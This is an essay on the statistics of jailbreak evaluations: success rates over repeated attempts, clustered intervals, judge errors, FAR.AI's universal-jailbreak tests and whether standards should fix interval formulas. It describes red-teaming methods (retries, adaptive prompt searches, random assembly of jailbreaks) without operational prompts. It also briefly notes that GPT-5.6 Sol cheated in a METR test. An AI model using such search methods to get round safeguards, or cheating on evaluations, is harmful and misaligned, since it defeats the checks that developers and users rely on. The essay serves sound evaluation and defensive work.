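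Suppose each request has a long-run success rate, *p*. The rate per attempt is the average of *p* over all requests. The rate within *k* attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The rate of *consistent success*, which requires all *k* attempts to succeed, is the average of *p*^*k*. As *k* grows, the rate within *k* attempts rises towards the share of requests that can ever succeed, and the consistent rate falls towards the share that never fail. An attacker who can retry easily and recognize a useful answer cares about success within *k* attempts. Consistent success matters more to someone who wants a prompt to reuse or pass on.

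Published comparisons sometimes mix these quantities. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2025) examines a study of *jailbreaks*, attacks that get a model to comply with a request it should refuse. The study reported a 31% success rate for a rival method, based on one response per request, and 89% for its own, based on the most promising of 392 responses. A request with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. Even with a correct interval around each figure, the comparison would not show which method works better.

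Much of a high attack success rate can come from simply repeating the requests. Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 unmodified requests to an older Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The study that introduced those requests had reported 31% for the same model with one response per request, and 88% for the best of its 17 attack methods. The two studies' judges were not identical, so the 83% and the 88% aren't strictly comparable. A success rate within 50 attempts is weak evidence of an attack method's effectiveness unless the report also gives the rate for 50 attempts with the unmodified requests.

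A report of consistent success also has to say what the evaluator repeated. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one. This lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge they tested, and they conclude that a single verdict overstates success. But the scores did not fall when they set the judge's temperature to zero, so the drop came from variation in the judge's verdicts, not in the attacked model's answers. Requiring ten unanimous verdicts also throws out real successes. A judge that recognizes a harmful response 95% of the time, with independent errors, will do so ten times in a row only about 60% of the time.

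### How many observations are there?

Several recent papers on jailbreaks use the Wilson interval, which is a sensible choice for rates near 0 or 1. Examples include *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026), *Automating Deception* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2025) and a paper by Monteuuis and colleagues. The interval can still be wrong if the formula is given the wrong value for *n*.

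Monteuuis and colleagues set *n* to 5,000 by multiplying 1,000 prompts by 5 seeds. A *seed* fixes the random choices in a run, so each new seed gives another run of the attack on the same prompt. This count is safe for a claim about those 1,000 prompts alone. In that case only the runs vary, and the Wilson formula allows for at least as much variation as independent runs produce, so the interval is too wide if anything. The count is also about right for a claim about a wider pool of prompts if all of them are equally vulnerable, because five runs on one prompt then give as much information as one run on each of five prompts.

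An interval that treats repeated runs on the same prompt as independent is too narrow if prompts differ in vulnerability and the claim is about the wider pool of prompts. With five runs on each of 1,000 prompts and a success rate of 50%, the margin of error is 1.4 points if all 5,000 runs are independent. It rises to 2.8 points with system A's intraclass correlation of 0.77, and to 3.1 points, the margin for 1,000 independent observations, if all five runs on a prompt always agree.

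The number of prompts is unclear. The appendix gives 1,000, but the results section attributes a 50-point difference between seeds partly to a "10-prompt evaluation set". The success rates quoted in the text, such as 96%, 80% and 32%, are consistent with 10 prompts and 5 seeds, since each of the 50 runs would count for two percentage points. For a success rate of 50%, the Wilson interval is 48.6% to 51.4% with 5,000 observations, 37% to 63% with 50, and 24% to 76% with 10. Reporting the number of distinct prompts beside each interval would have made this clear.

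Pratap and colleagues tested defences on 100 prompts and six models. They report that one defence missed a jailbreak in 91 of 283 records, or 32%, with an interval of 27% to 38%. The records come from running the same prompts at three settings of the defence, and the attack success rate was identical at all three. If the three runs always agreed, the data would contain only about 94 independent results, and the interval would widen to 24% to 42%.

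They also compared each model with and without a defence on the same 100 prompts, using chi-square tests that they describe as unpaired. Successful attacks on one model fell from 56 to 49, with a p-value of about 0.32. A paired test could give a very different p-value, depending on how many prompts changed outcome. If only seven prompts changed, all from success to failure, the mid-p value would be 0.008. If 51 prompts stopped succeeding and 44 started, it would be about 0.47. The defence may have had a real effect that the unpaired test missed.

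### When no attack succeeds

Suppose a patched version of system A has no successes in 500 attempts, again five on each of 100 requests. The clustered standard error is then zero, so the evaluator has to base the interval on the probability of seeing no successes, as in the earlier example of 50 failed attempts.

If none of 500 attempts across 100 requests succeeds, and every attempt is independent with the same success rate, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3/500, or 0.6%. If only the requests are independent, it is safer to count each request once, which raises the bound to 3/100, or 3%. Both bounds are one-sided, and the two-sided equivalents are 0.7% and 3.6%.

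The 0.6% bound is valid for a claim about these 100 requests alone, provided that repeated attempts at a request are independent. The requests don't have to be equally vulnerable, because for any given average success rate, 500 failures are most likely when all the requests share that rate.

The upper bound on the attack success rate in the wider pool is 3% if we assume nothing about repeated attempts. If 3% of the requests in the pool always succeeded and the rest never did, a random draw of 100 would miss all of the dangerous requests 4.8% of the time, and repeating the harmless ones would never reveal the problem.

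The truth may lie between these extremes. If the requests' success rates follow a Beta distribution with mean *r* and intraclass correlation *ρ*, the chance that one request fails all five attempts is the product of

1 − *rd* / (*d* + *j*), for *j* = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, where *d* = 1/*ρ* − 1

The evaluator raises this product to the power of 100 and finds the *r* at which it equals 5%:

| Intraclass correlation | 95% upper bound on the rate per attempt |
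|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% |
| 0.25 | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 1.3% |
| 0.77, as in the original system A | 2.0% |
| 1 | 3.0% |

The 500 identical failures don't show which row applies. The correlation from the unpatched system is a poor guide, because the patch may have blocked exactly those requests that always succeeded. Unless the evaluator can defend a lower correlation, the report should give a bound of 3% for the wider pool. Repeating the same requests can't lower that bound. A bound of 1% requires about 300 independent failures, each on a different request.

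Kumarappan and Mujoo recorded no successes in 500 offensive-content scenarios for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and reported an interval of 0.0% to 0.8%. A language model had generated the scenarios by listing 100 categories and then five topics in each. If the claim covers only those 100 categories, an upper limit of 0.8% is reasonable. If the categories represent a wider set, and topics in the same category tend to have the same outcome, the upper limit could be as high as 3.7%. All 500 scenarios also used the same template, so neither limit covers other wordings.

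An attack success rate of zero for one kind of attack is weak evidence about other kinds. Pratap and colleagues tested six models, and four refused all 100 single-message prompts, which gives a Wilson upper limit of 3.7% for each. In a separate test with four-turn conversations, attacks on the same four models succeeded 5% to 76% of the time. The 3.7% limit was correct for prompts like those in the first test, but it didn't cover the conversations, which came from a different population.

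### Searches that adapt and stop early

The formulas for a rate per attempt assume that the evaluator fixed the number of attempts in advance. Many attacks instead stop as soon as one attempt succeeds, which saves money but distorts that rate.

Suppose the evaluator of the original system A had stopped trying each request after its first success. The eight requests that always succeed would take one attempt each, while the 82 that never succeed would still take five. On average, the evaluator would make about 440 attempts and record 18 successes. Dividing successes by attempts gives 4.1%, about a third of the true 12%, because the easiest requests contribute the fewest attempts. Calculating a rate for each request and then averaging gives 14.2%, which is too high because a lucky early success ends the attempts before later failures can lower that request's rate. A Wilson interval around either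 figure would be centred on the wrong value.

The rate within five attempts is still 18%, since stopping after a success can't change whether a request succeeded at least once. The same records also show the share of requests that had succeeded by the first attempt, the second and so on. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, suggest plotting this share against the number of attempts. Each point can have a Wilson interval, with *n* as the number of requests.

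An adaptive attack uses earlier responses to choose the next prompt, so its attempts have no common success rate. The unit of analysis is therefore the whole search, and repeating it means starting again with a new seed. Several searches on the same request form a cluster, as several attempts do. The measured success rate also depends on the search limit, which was 10,000 variants of each prompt in one attack tested by Monteuuis and colleagues.

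Searching for attack prompts can also select ones that succeeded by chance, so a prompt's first success overstates how well it will work again. Monteuuis and colleagues found that accepting a prompt during the search only after ten harmful verdicts, instead of one, raised its later rate of consistent success by 12 to 30 points. To measure how reliable the prompts are, an evaluator should test them on fresh responses after the search ends.

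Judge errors accumulate in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if every attempt fails and a judge wrongly marks 1% of failures as successes, 39.5% of requests will have at least one false success after 50 attempts each. With 10,000 attempts per request, an error rate of one in 10,000 would produce a false success on 63% of requests. Both calculations assume that errors are independent. A judge that looks accurate on single responses may therefore be unusable in a long search.

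### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues focus mainly on errors that a sampling interval leaves out. They treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a quantity that a *threat model* defines. The threat model specifies what counts as success, which harmful goals matter and how often each arises, and what resources the attacker has.

They argue that two success rates are comparable if two conditions hold. *Conceptual coherence* requires that comparing the underlying quantities makes sense. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would fail this condition, as does comparing a success rate based on one response with one based on 392. *Measurement validity* requires that the requests and the judge capture those quantities.

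Poorly chosen requests can make an attack success rate less valid, whatever attack is used. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy they were meant to violate. Complying with one would clearly violate the policy; seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A model that complied with the two acceptable requests would get a worse safety score.

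Few published success rates fully meet these conditions, though some conclusions may hold without them. Monteuuis and colleagues found the same ranking of attack methods however many harmful verdicts they required. But Nguyen and colleagues found that a ranking reversed when they changed the number of attempts. On one model, an attack method that could produce up to 25 responses per request had a success rate of 64%, compared with 32% for a method that produced only one. When both could produce up to five, the first method's rate was 16% and the second's was 66%. The change also reduced the number of separate searches, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

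Each of those rates comes from 50 requests. Even in an unpaired calculation, the two gaps are 3.4 and 5.9 standard errors, so the choice of requests is unlikely to explain them. Nguyen and colleagues ran each full procedure only once and don't know how much another run would differ, so they don't claim statistical significance.

### Attack settings

Attack methods have settings, and researchers usually report only a few of them. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested two methods on 100 requests across a grid of settings. These are their results for the model Mistral-7B:

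| | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Settings tested | 9 | 36 |
| Success rate with the best setting | 69% | 81% |
| Average over all settings | 39.7% | 15.9% |
| Requests that succeeded with at least one setting | 88% | 100% |

The Wilson interval for 69 successes in 100 is 59% to 77%. This is reasonable for that setting but does not apply to the other eight. The best score in a grid is also probably a little too high because of luck. Running the best-scoring setting again on new requests would remove this bias.

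Maple and colleagues propose reporting how far the average falls below the best result, along with the share of requests that succeeded with at least one setting. Both numbers are informative, but they depend on which settings the grid includes. In the larger grid, six settings had success rates between 49% and 81%, and the other 30 had rates of 28% or less. Adding more poor settings would lower the average without making the attack any less dangerous.

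Repetition also raises the share of requests that succeeded with at least one setting, since trying 36 settings gives the attacker 36 attempts. Maple and colleagues conclude that different settings succeed on different requests. To separate that effect from repetition, they would have to compare this share with the share that succeeded at least once in 36 attempts at the best setting. A report should therefore list the success rate for each setting tested. An average with an interval makes sense only if the evaluator can say how real attackers choose among the settings.

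### Changing the judge

Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, measured the effect of changing only the judge. They ran Garak, a program that automates many types of attack, on three models and collected about 23,000 responses. They compared the verdicts of Garak's default judges, most of which look for fixed patterns in the text, with those of a language model judging the same responses. The verdicts differed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half of responses in six of those categories.

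Erez and colleagues had a second language model, the verifier, rejudge responses that a language model judge had already scored. They then drew a band around each attack success rate, extending in each direction by the share of responses on which the judge and verifier disagreed. Some bands extended 33 points either way. They call the bands confidence intervals, but the bands have no stated coverage and don't shrink with more data. The bands show how far the success rate could move if the verifier's verdicts replaced the judge's, though the actual change may be smaller because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out. This is useful as long as readers don't mistake it for sampling error.

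Nguyen and colleagues report the most extreme example. One family of attacks succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) according to a judge that looks for refusal phrases, in 94 (62.7%) according to a trained classifier, and in 4 (2.7%) according to a language model with written criteria. If we treat the 150 cases as independent, the Wilson intervals for the highest and lowest figures are 92% to 98% and 1% to 7%. In a manual check of 50 responses, 31 merely restated the request in English, and the phrase-matching judge counted these as successes because they contained no refusal.

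No judge was always the strictest. For another attack method, the classifier labeled none of 150 cases as successes and the language model labeled 56. Nobody had checked the language model against human labels in this setting, so the disagreement alone doesn't show which judge was right.

### Correcting for judge errors

If people label some of the responses, the evaluator can estimate the judge's errors and correct the score. Chouldechova and colleagues give the basic relation:

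expected score = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of failures it marks as successes. In their example, two systems have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the expected scores are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first system, and a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the second. With 1,000 independent requests per system, a typical interval for the difference would run from about 10 to 18 percentage points, although the true difference is zero.

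If the judge's error rates are the same for both systems, it only shrinks the difference between them, multiplying it by TPR − FPR. This favours neither system, but the smaller difference is harder to detect.

The simplest correction subtracts the judge's net error from its score. Erez and colleagues had a person label 200 randomly chosen responses to check the verifier. It had marked 10 failures as successes and missed 4 successes, so it overstated the success rate by 6/200, or 3 points. The standard error of this correction is the paired standard error for yes/no results, with the judge and the person in place of the two systems:

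√( ( (10 + 4)/200 − 0.03² ) / 200 ) = 0.019, or 1.9 points

The correction is therefore 3 points, with a margin of about 3.6 points that remains even if the verifier then judges a million responses.

Suppose people checked 200 further responses from system A and found the same numbers of errors. The corrected success rate is 12% − 3%, or 9%. If the labelled responses are separate from the original 500 attempts, the two variances add. Treating the 200 labels as independent gives these intervals:

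| Claim about system A | Interval if the judge is always right | Interval after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| These 100 requests | 10.6% to 13.4% | about 5% to 13% |
| The wider pool | 6.2% to 17.8% | about 2% to 16% |

For the 100 requests alone, the interval becomes almost three times as wide, because the labels are now the main source of uncertainty. The evaluator would need about 1,400 labels to reduce the correction's standard error to that of the original score. For the wider pool, the choice of requests still contributes most of the uncertainty, so the interval widens by less than a fifth.

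When successes are rare, a random sample for labelling contains few of them. Labelling every attempt the judge marked as a success, plus a random sample of the rest, is more efficient. For system A, people could check all 60 reported successes and 100 of the 440 reported failures. If they found no missed successes in those 100, then by the rule of three, up to 3% of the 440 (about 13 attempts) could still be missed successes, which would add 2.6 percentage points to the success rate.

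A result of zero successes is also weaker evidence if the judge misses some successes. If the judge catches only 90% of them, the evaluator has to divide the upper bound by 0.9, so 3% becomes 3.3%. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is also uncertain. Kumarappan and Mujoo report that their judge caught 94% of the successes that human reviewers confirmed. Based on their other figures, this was about 32 out of 34, which gives a Wilson interval of 81% to 98%.

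The correction has to use labelled responses from the system being tested. The same figures from Kumarappan and Mujoo imply about 300 labelled responses and a false positive rate of roughly 1.5%. At that rate, 500 refusals should have produced seven or eight false successes, but Gemini 2.5 Flash had none. The judge must have made fewer errors on Gemini's answers than on the other models' answers, and applying the overall error rate would have given Gemini a success rate below zero. Comparing two systems therefore requires a labelled sample from each, and the interval for the difference has to include the uncertainty of both corrections.

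Human labels contain errors too. Erez and colleagues used labels from one person, the paper's first author. A second labeller would show how often reasonable people disagree. They may disagree partly about what counts as a success, such as whether a vague or incorrect answer to a harmful request qualifies. No correction formula can resolve that question, so the evaluator should publish a separate success rate and interval for each definition.

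## Should standards prescribe an interval formula or require disclosure of the test design?

The evaluator of system A had to choose an estimand, a sampling unit, a formula and a judge, and each choice changed the interval. A standard could make some of these choices by prescribing a formula, such as a 95% Wilson interval for every success rate. Or it could let evaluators choose if they describe the test design and justify their method. Official guidance tends towards the second approach, but it calls for only part of the description a reader would need.

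### What current guidance asks for

The main US document on reporting is NIST AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST released it as a draft on 30 January 2026. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the contents as "preliminary best practices" for voluntary adoption and invites comments until 31 March. In July, the international network NAAIMES published a guide for outside evaluators that still cites the initial draft.

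According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, the draft recommends that evaluators quantify uncertainty with confidence intervals or standard errors. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response from researchers at Princeton University, quotes more of the draft. Like Miller, the draft distinguishes variation in the model's answers from variation due to the hypothetical sampling of test items. It suggests that evaluators "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results" and warns that an analysis may leave out other sources of variation, such as the format of the prompt. None of these passages specifies a formula for calculating the intervals or standard errors.

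The Princeton researchers want repeated attempts at each task to be a basic requirement, whereas the draft treats the number of attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They made five attempts per task in a study of 14 models. They point out that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an AI agent that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails on different tasks each time, and that only the first kind is suited to targeted repairs. For a claim about a wider pool of items, though, compulsory repeats can take money away from new items, which would have improved the precision of system A's score far more. Repeating a subset of the items would often be enough to measure consistency.

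NIST's completed publication on statistical models, AI 800-3, goes further on disclosure. NIST says there is "no one-size-fits-all formula" for quantifying performance and argues for "explicitly adopting a model for analyzing evaluation results and disclosing related assumptions". It also wants evaluators to define explicitly whichever kind of accuracy they choose.

In its guide, NAAIMES, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, asks evaluators for "appropriate uncertainty quantification, such as standard errors, confidence intervals, or credible intervals". It also tells them to document how they combined several attempts at an item, keep full logs and check an AI judge against human labels. The guide excludes the interpretation of results and red-team testing, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, so it offers no direct guidance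 to an evaluator who reports an attack success rate.

When evaluators adjust prompts or settings to get the best performance from a model, NAAIMES suggests reserving 20% to 30% of the items for the final score so that the adjustments don't inflate it. Following this suggestion could affect an interval more than any choice of formula. If system A's evaluator had reserved 25 of the 100 requests, the standard error for the wider pool would have doubled to about 5.9 points. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of items usually matters more.

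NIST is pursuing both uniform and custom tests. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a service, announced in July 2026, that tests models on hidden datasets with common metrics and scoring. NIST AI 200-2, a draft from August, helps organizations build their own evaluations. The American National Standards Institute's notice *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this approach with "one-size-fits-all tests".

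NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft about how much advanced AI helps people with a task, is open for comment until 22 February 2027. NIST also plans to submit a preliminary text on AI testing to INCITS/AI, a committee led by the private sector, as a proposal for a voluntary consensus standard. Such a committee could decide to prescribe an interval formula.

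### The case for a fixed formula

A prescribed formula would prevent two developers from attaching very different margins of error to the same data. It would also be easy to audit. Anyone with a calculator can check a Wilson interval from the number of successes and observations, but a hierarchical model is much harder to check.

A prescribed formula also limits an evaluator's freedom to try several methods and publish the most flattering result. Evaluators have this freedom even after they have correctly identified the estimand and the clusters. For system A's success rate over the wider pool, the upper limit is 17.8% with the *t* interval, about 18% with the cluster bootstrap, 19.0% with the Wilson interval and an effective sample size, and 19.2% with the adjusted Clopper-Pearson interval. If a contract requires the upper limit to be below 18.5%, the system passes with the first two methods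 and fails with the other two. A reader who sees only the published interval can't tell whether the evaluator tried other methods.

Experts don't always choose good methods, either. The earlier sections include a jailbreak study that treated five runs on each prompt as independent, a statistical framework that compares systems by checking whether their intervals overlap, and a software package that chooses an unnecessarily cautious test for paired results. All three came from researchers who were trying to improve evaluation practice. Evaluators with less training, who might otherwise report no interval, could reasonably prefer a prescribed formula.

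The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that evaluation results increasingly inform credentials, regulatory compliance and insurance, and asks NIST to acknowledge readers without technical training. An insurer comparing twenty systems will probably not read twenty statistical appendices, but if every report uses the same procedure, the insurer has to learn its weaknesses only once.

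### How an evaluator can follow a formula and still mislead

Suppose a standard told evaluators to compute a Wilson interval from all attempts. For system A, that gives 9.4% to 15.1%, which is wrong for both the wider pool and the 100 requests alone. The evaluator would have followed the standard, and the auditor would find no mistake in the arithmetic.

The rule would also reward evaluators for simply repeating the same requests. If the evaluator made 50 attempts at each request and the success rate stayed at 12%, the prescribed interval would shrink to 11.1% to 12.9%. The correct margin for the wider pool of requests would still be about 5.7 percentage points, hardly less than with five attempts. A developer required to report a margin below one point could do so without testing any new requests.

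Prescribing a clustered interval instead, with each request as a cluster, would work for a claim about system A's wider pool of requests, but it would be wrong for a claim about the 100 requests alone and for a reading test whose builders sampled passages. If the standard added exceptions for those cases, the correct formula would depend on the estimand and the sampling unit. The evaluator would then have to disclose both so that others could check whether the right formula was used. I think this is the decisive objection to prescribing a formula by itself.

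Leaving the method entirely to the evaluator is no better. A standard that requires only "a suitable method" allows a margin of 1.4 points or about 6 points for system A, and either result can be labelled a "95% confidence interval". If a customer's limit is 15%, the first interval lies entirely below it and the second extends well above it. The first is correct for a claim about 100 known requests, and the second for a claim about requests of that kind. The customer needs to know which claim the evaluator is making, and cannot tell from the label or the word "suitable".

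A fixed formula works much better when the standard also fixes the test. NIST's testing service uses the same data, metrics and scoring for every model, so the organizers can work out one appropriate interval formula and apply it to all of them. A contract can do the same by specifying the requests, the number of attempts, the judge and the pass mark. General guidance can't, because evaluators will apply it to tests its writers have never seen.

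### A fixed rule in practice

The Minimal Standard for Safeguards, from the AI safety research organization FAR.AI, shows both the benefits and the limits of a fixed rule. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) presents the standard, which covers help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It requires safeguards good enough that no known or easily discovered jailbreak of certain listed types "can reliably elicit operational compliance".

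The accompanying test defines "reliably" numerically. A jailbreak counts as *universal* in a domain if it succeeds on at least 54 (75%) of that domain's 72 harmful requests. To save money, the testers first try each jailbreak on 8 requests and then on 24 others, and drop it if it succeeds on fewer than half at either stage.

The results are easy to compare because every model was tested with the same jailbreaks, requests and judge. Out of 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks, 63 were universal in at least one domain against Grok 4.5, 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Any reasonable interval method would show a clear difference between Grok 4.5's 63 and the two zeros.

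The pass mark is less precise for an individual jailbreak. The Wilson interval for 54 successes in 72 requests is 64% to 84%. A jailbreak with a true success rate of 70% would still reach the mark in the final stage about one time in five, if the requests are independent and the judge is accurate.

The judge's errors probably matter more. Timm and colleagues compared its verdicts with human labels on 600 responses. It missed 23.6% of the real successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. If these rates applied to every jailbreak, a jailbreak would need a true success rate of about 98% to score 75% on average. In biology the judge missed a third of the successes, so even a jailbreak that always worked would score only about 67% on average and would usually fall short of 75%.

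The random search found no universal jailbreaks in biology against any of the four models, and the judge's errors may be part of the reason. This calculation is rough because error rates probably vary between jailbreaks and the biology figure comes from only 60 real successes. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed jailbreaks but found no sign that this changes the comparison between models. Readers can examine the problem only because the report includes the judge's error rates.

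Timm and colleagues also attach 95% Wilson intervals to the numbers of universal jailbreaks they found. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random from a huge pool, and 63 of them were universal against Grok 4.5. The interval, about 5% to 8%, is a sensible estimate of the share of universal jailbreaks in that pool. One experienced tester chose another 500 combinations by hand, and 385 of those were universal against Grok 4.5. The same formula gives 73% to 80%, but there is no clear population to which this range could apply. Readers therefore need to know how the testers built each set to judge what its interval means.

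Even a precisely stated rule can miss its intended error rate. The report estimates, separately from the standard, what an attacker would have to spend, and it assumes that the attacker confirms each promising jailbreak on 103 requests. Timm and colleagues calculated this number for a one-sided test that would accept a jailbreak with a true success rate of 75% only 5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 85% at least 80% of the time. But their cost formula accepts any jailbreak that reaches 78 successes out of 103. A jailbreak with a true rate of 75% would do so almost half the time, and a 5% error rate would require a threshold of about 85. The formula also marks down borderline success rates before applying the rule, but the chance of accepting such a jailbreak is still more than a third. The mismatch affects the estimated costs, but the ranking of the models was the same under every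 setting that Timm and colleagues tried.

### Software defaults

Many evaluators will report the interval or standard error that their software prints. NAAIMES recommends established software, such as the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, because it reduces programming errors and makes results easier to reproduce.

Inspect's built-in scoring tools report accuracy with a standard error by default. When an item has several attempts, the software averages them before applying the simple-average method. For system A, this gives 2.94 points, the correct standard error for the wider pool. With these defaults, even an evaluator who never thought about repeated attempts would avoid the most common mistake.

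The same default is wrong for a reading test with several questions per passage, unless the evaluator specifies which questions belong together. Miller found that clustering tripled the standard error on DROP, so the default standard error there would be about a third of the correct one. The default would also be too large for a claim about the test items alone, and zero if no attack succeeded. Software developers could prevent some of these errors by having the program ask for the estimand and the sampling unit before it prints an interval.

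### Two precedents from medicine

Medical researchers faced the same choice and mostly opted for disclosure. CONSORT is a checklist for reports of randomized trials that many journals ask authors to follow. An extension published in 2004 and revised in 2012 covers *cluster trials*, which assign treatments to whole groups, such as hospitals or villages. Authors who follow it should report how many clusters they randomized, how they allowed for clustering in the sample size and the analysis, and the intraclass correlation for each main outcome. They may choose their own statistical method.

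The evidence on compliance is mixed. Ivers and colleagues (2011) reviewed 300 cluster trials published between 2000 and 2008. After the extension appeared in 2004, reporting improved significantly on 5 of 14 items, including the number of clusters, but the trials' methods did not improve significantly. This suggests that a checklist can change what researchers report without changing how they analyse their data. The review may understate the long-term effect, because researchers had probably designed some of the later trials before then.

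The second precedent, known as ICH E9(R1), is a 2019 guideline that drug regulators and companies developed together. It asks researchers to define the estimand before they choose an analysis. The definition has five parts:

- the treatments under comparison
- the patients the claim is about
- the outcome for each patient
- the handling of events that complicate the outcome, such as a patient stopping the drug
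- the summary measure, such as a difference in averages

This translates well to AI evaluation. The treatment becomes the system with its settings and safeguards, and the patients become the items. The outcome might be success within five attempts, and the summary an average or a ratio. The complicating events would include timeouts, broken software and cheating. An evaluator should decide in advance how to handle these events, because the choice can change the result. In METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimated time horizon depended heavily on how cheating was handled.

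Drug regulators can question a trial's plan before it starts and reject a weak application afterwards. No one can enforce a voluntary guide for AI evaluators, so we should expect lower compliance. The closest existing requirement may be the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. As NAAIMES notes, the code's safety chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. These goals are broad enough that an evaluator could claim to meet them without stating an estimand.

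### Required disclosures with default formulas

A better standard would combine the two approaches by requiring evaluators to disclose the design and then giving a default formula for each common design. The defaults would address the weakness that Ivers and colleagues found, because an evaluator who correctly described the clusters would also be told how to analyse them. This is one possible set for success rates and comparisons, with the results for the running example:

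| Claim and data | Default 95% interval | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate over a wider pool, one attempt per independent item | Wilson interval | 7.0% to 19.8%, for 12 successes on 100 requests |
| Success rate over a wider pool, with clusters or repeated attempts | Wilson interval with the effective sample size | 7.4% to 19.0% |
| Success rate on the listed items only, at least two attempts per item | Score ± 1.96 standard errors, from the within-item variance | 10.6% to 13.4% |
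| Difference between two systems on the same items, over a wider pool | *t* interval for the paired differences, clustered if necessary | 1.5 to 6.5 points |
| No successes, claim about a wider pool | Clopper-Pearson interval, with *n* as the number of independently drawn clusters | 0% to 3.6%, for the patched system |

With fewer than about ten clusters, it would be better for a standard to set no default interval formula, because the interval would look more reliable than it is. The evaluator could publish each cluster's results and, if an interval is essential, show how it changes with the choice of prior.

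People will disagree about some of these defaults. In the second row, for example, the adjusted Clopper-Pearson interval would also be reasonable. But its limits differ from the Wilson limits by less than a percentage point, so which interval is chosen matters less than choosing it before anyone sees the results. Evaluators should be free to use another method if they give the reason and print the default interval next to it, so that reports stay comparable.

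The defaults work only if the evaluator supplies the information needed to choose among them. The second table lists those disclosures, with a possible entry for system A and the main cost of each:

| Disclosure | Entry for system A | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Estimand | Success rate per attempt, over the pool of similar requests | The evaluator has to commit to a claim |
| Sampling unit | One request, drawn at random from the pool | Older benchmarks may have no record of how their items were chosen |
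| Counts | 100 requests, each a cluster of 5 attempts; 500 attempts in total | Almost none |
| Pairing | System B received the same requests; the paired standard error is 1.27 points | A large leaderboard needs a figure for every pair |
| Judge | The scoring rule, and error rates from human labels on system A's responses | Skilled labelling, repeated for each system |
| Formula | The default, or another method with a reason | Time for statistical review |
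| Item-level results | Successes out of five on each request, for both systems | Risk of exposing the test |

Most of these entries take a sentence or less. They would have resolved several problems from earlier sections, such as the uncertainty over whether the jailbreak study used 10 prompts or 1,000. The customer with the 15% limit would see the words "these 100 requests only" beside the margin of 1.4 points.

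Disclosure doesn't stop an evaluator from choosing the estimand after seeing which one gives the better result. The usual safeguard is *preregistration*, in which researchers record their objectives and methods before collecting data. NAAIMES describes it as best practice for AI evaluations. For a routine test, the evaluator could fill in the first, second, fifth and sixth rows of the table in advance and publish them with a date. The evaluator could still change them later, but readers could see the changes.

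A disclosure form also can't show that its entries are true. An evaluator might write "drawn at random from the pool" about requests that someone picked from old jailbreak collections. To check the entry, an auditor would need to see how the team built the list of requests, so a standard used for certification should require the team to keep a record of how it did so.

### Releasing the results for each item

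Item-level results are the most useful disclosure because they let others redo the analysis. With system A's results for each request, a reader could calculate every interval in the table of defaults, compare A with B, or group the requests differently, so the evaluator's choice of formula would matter much less. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue more broadly that a rigorous science of AI evaluation needs item-level data. They see it as a way to diagnose faults in a benchmark, such as unjustified design choices and metrics that don't match their purpose.

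The main objection to disclosure is that publishing test questions can ruin the test, since developers may train on them, deliberately or not. NAAIMES recommends keeping questions or answers private for this reason. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* quotes a similar argument from Scale AI, which built a chemistry test with NIST's AI centre and is withholding the data. For attack tests, publishing a successful prompt or the response to it could also help someone do harm.

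However, readers could recalculate an interval without the text of the questions. They would need only a file with an anonymous code for each item, a code for its cluster, and the result of each attempt. For systems A and B, that is a spreadsheet of 100 rows. If different teams used the same codes, judge, and settings, readers could also make paired comparisons between the systems those teams tested.

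Readers can't tell from anonymous results whether the judge was right or whether two requests were nearly identical. They need the full records, which the Princeton researchers also want for finding serious failures that an accuracy score would hide. Limited access is a reasonable compromise for dangerous material. Timm and colleagues published their report without the operational details of successful jailbreaks, and offer the full version on request to governments, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers.

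Small evaluators may not be able to do everything in the table, and NAAIMES leaves open which practices they should put first. They could start with the quickest. Reporting the estimand, the sampling unit and the counts, and providing an anonymous results file, takes perhaps an hour if the team kept good records, while human labels could take days. An evaluator who can't get the labels can still state that nobody has checked the judge on this system, so that readers don't mistake the interval for the whole uncertainty.
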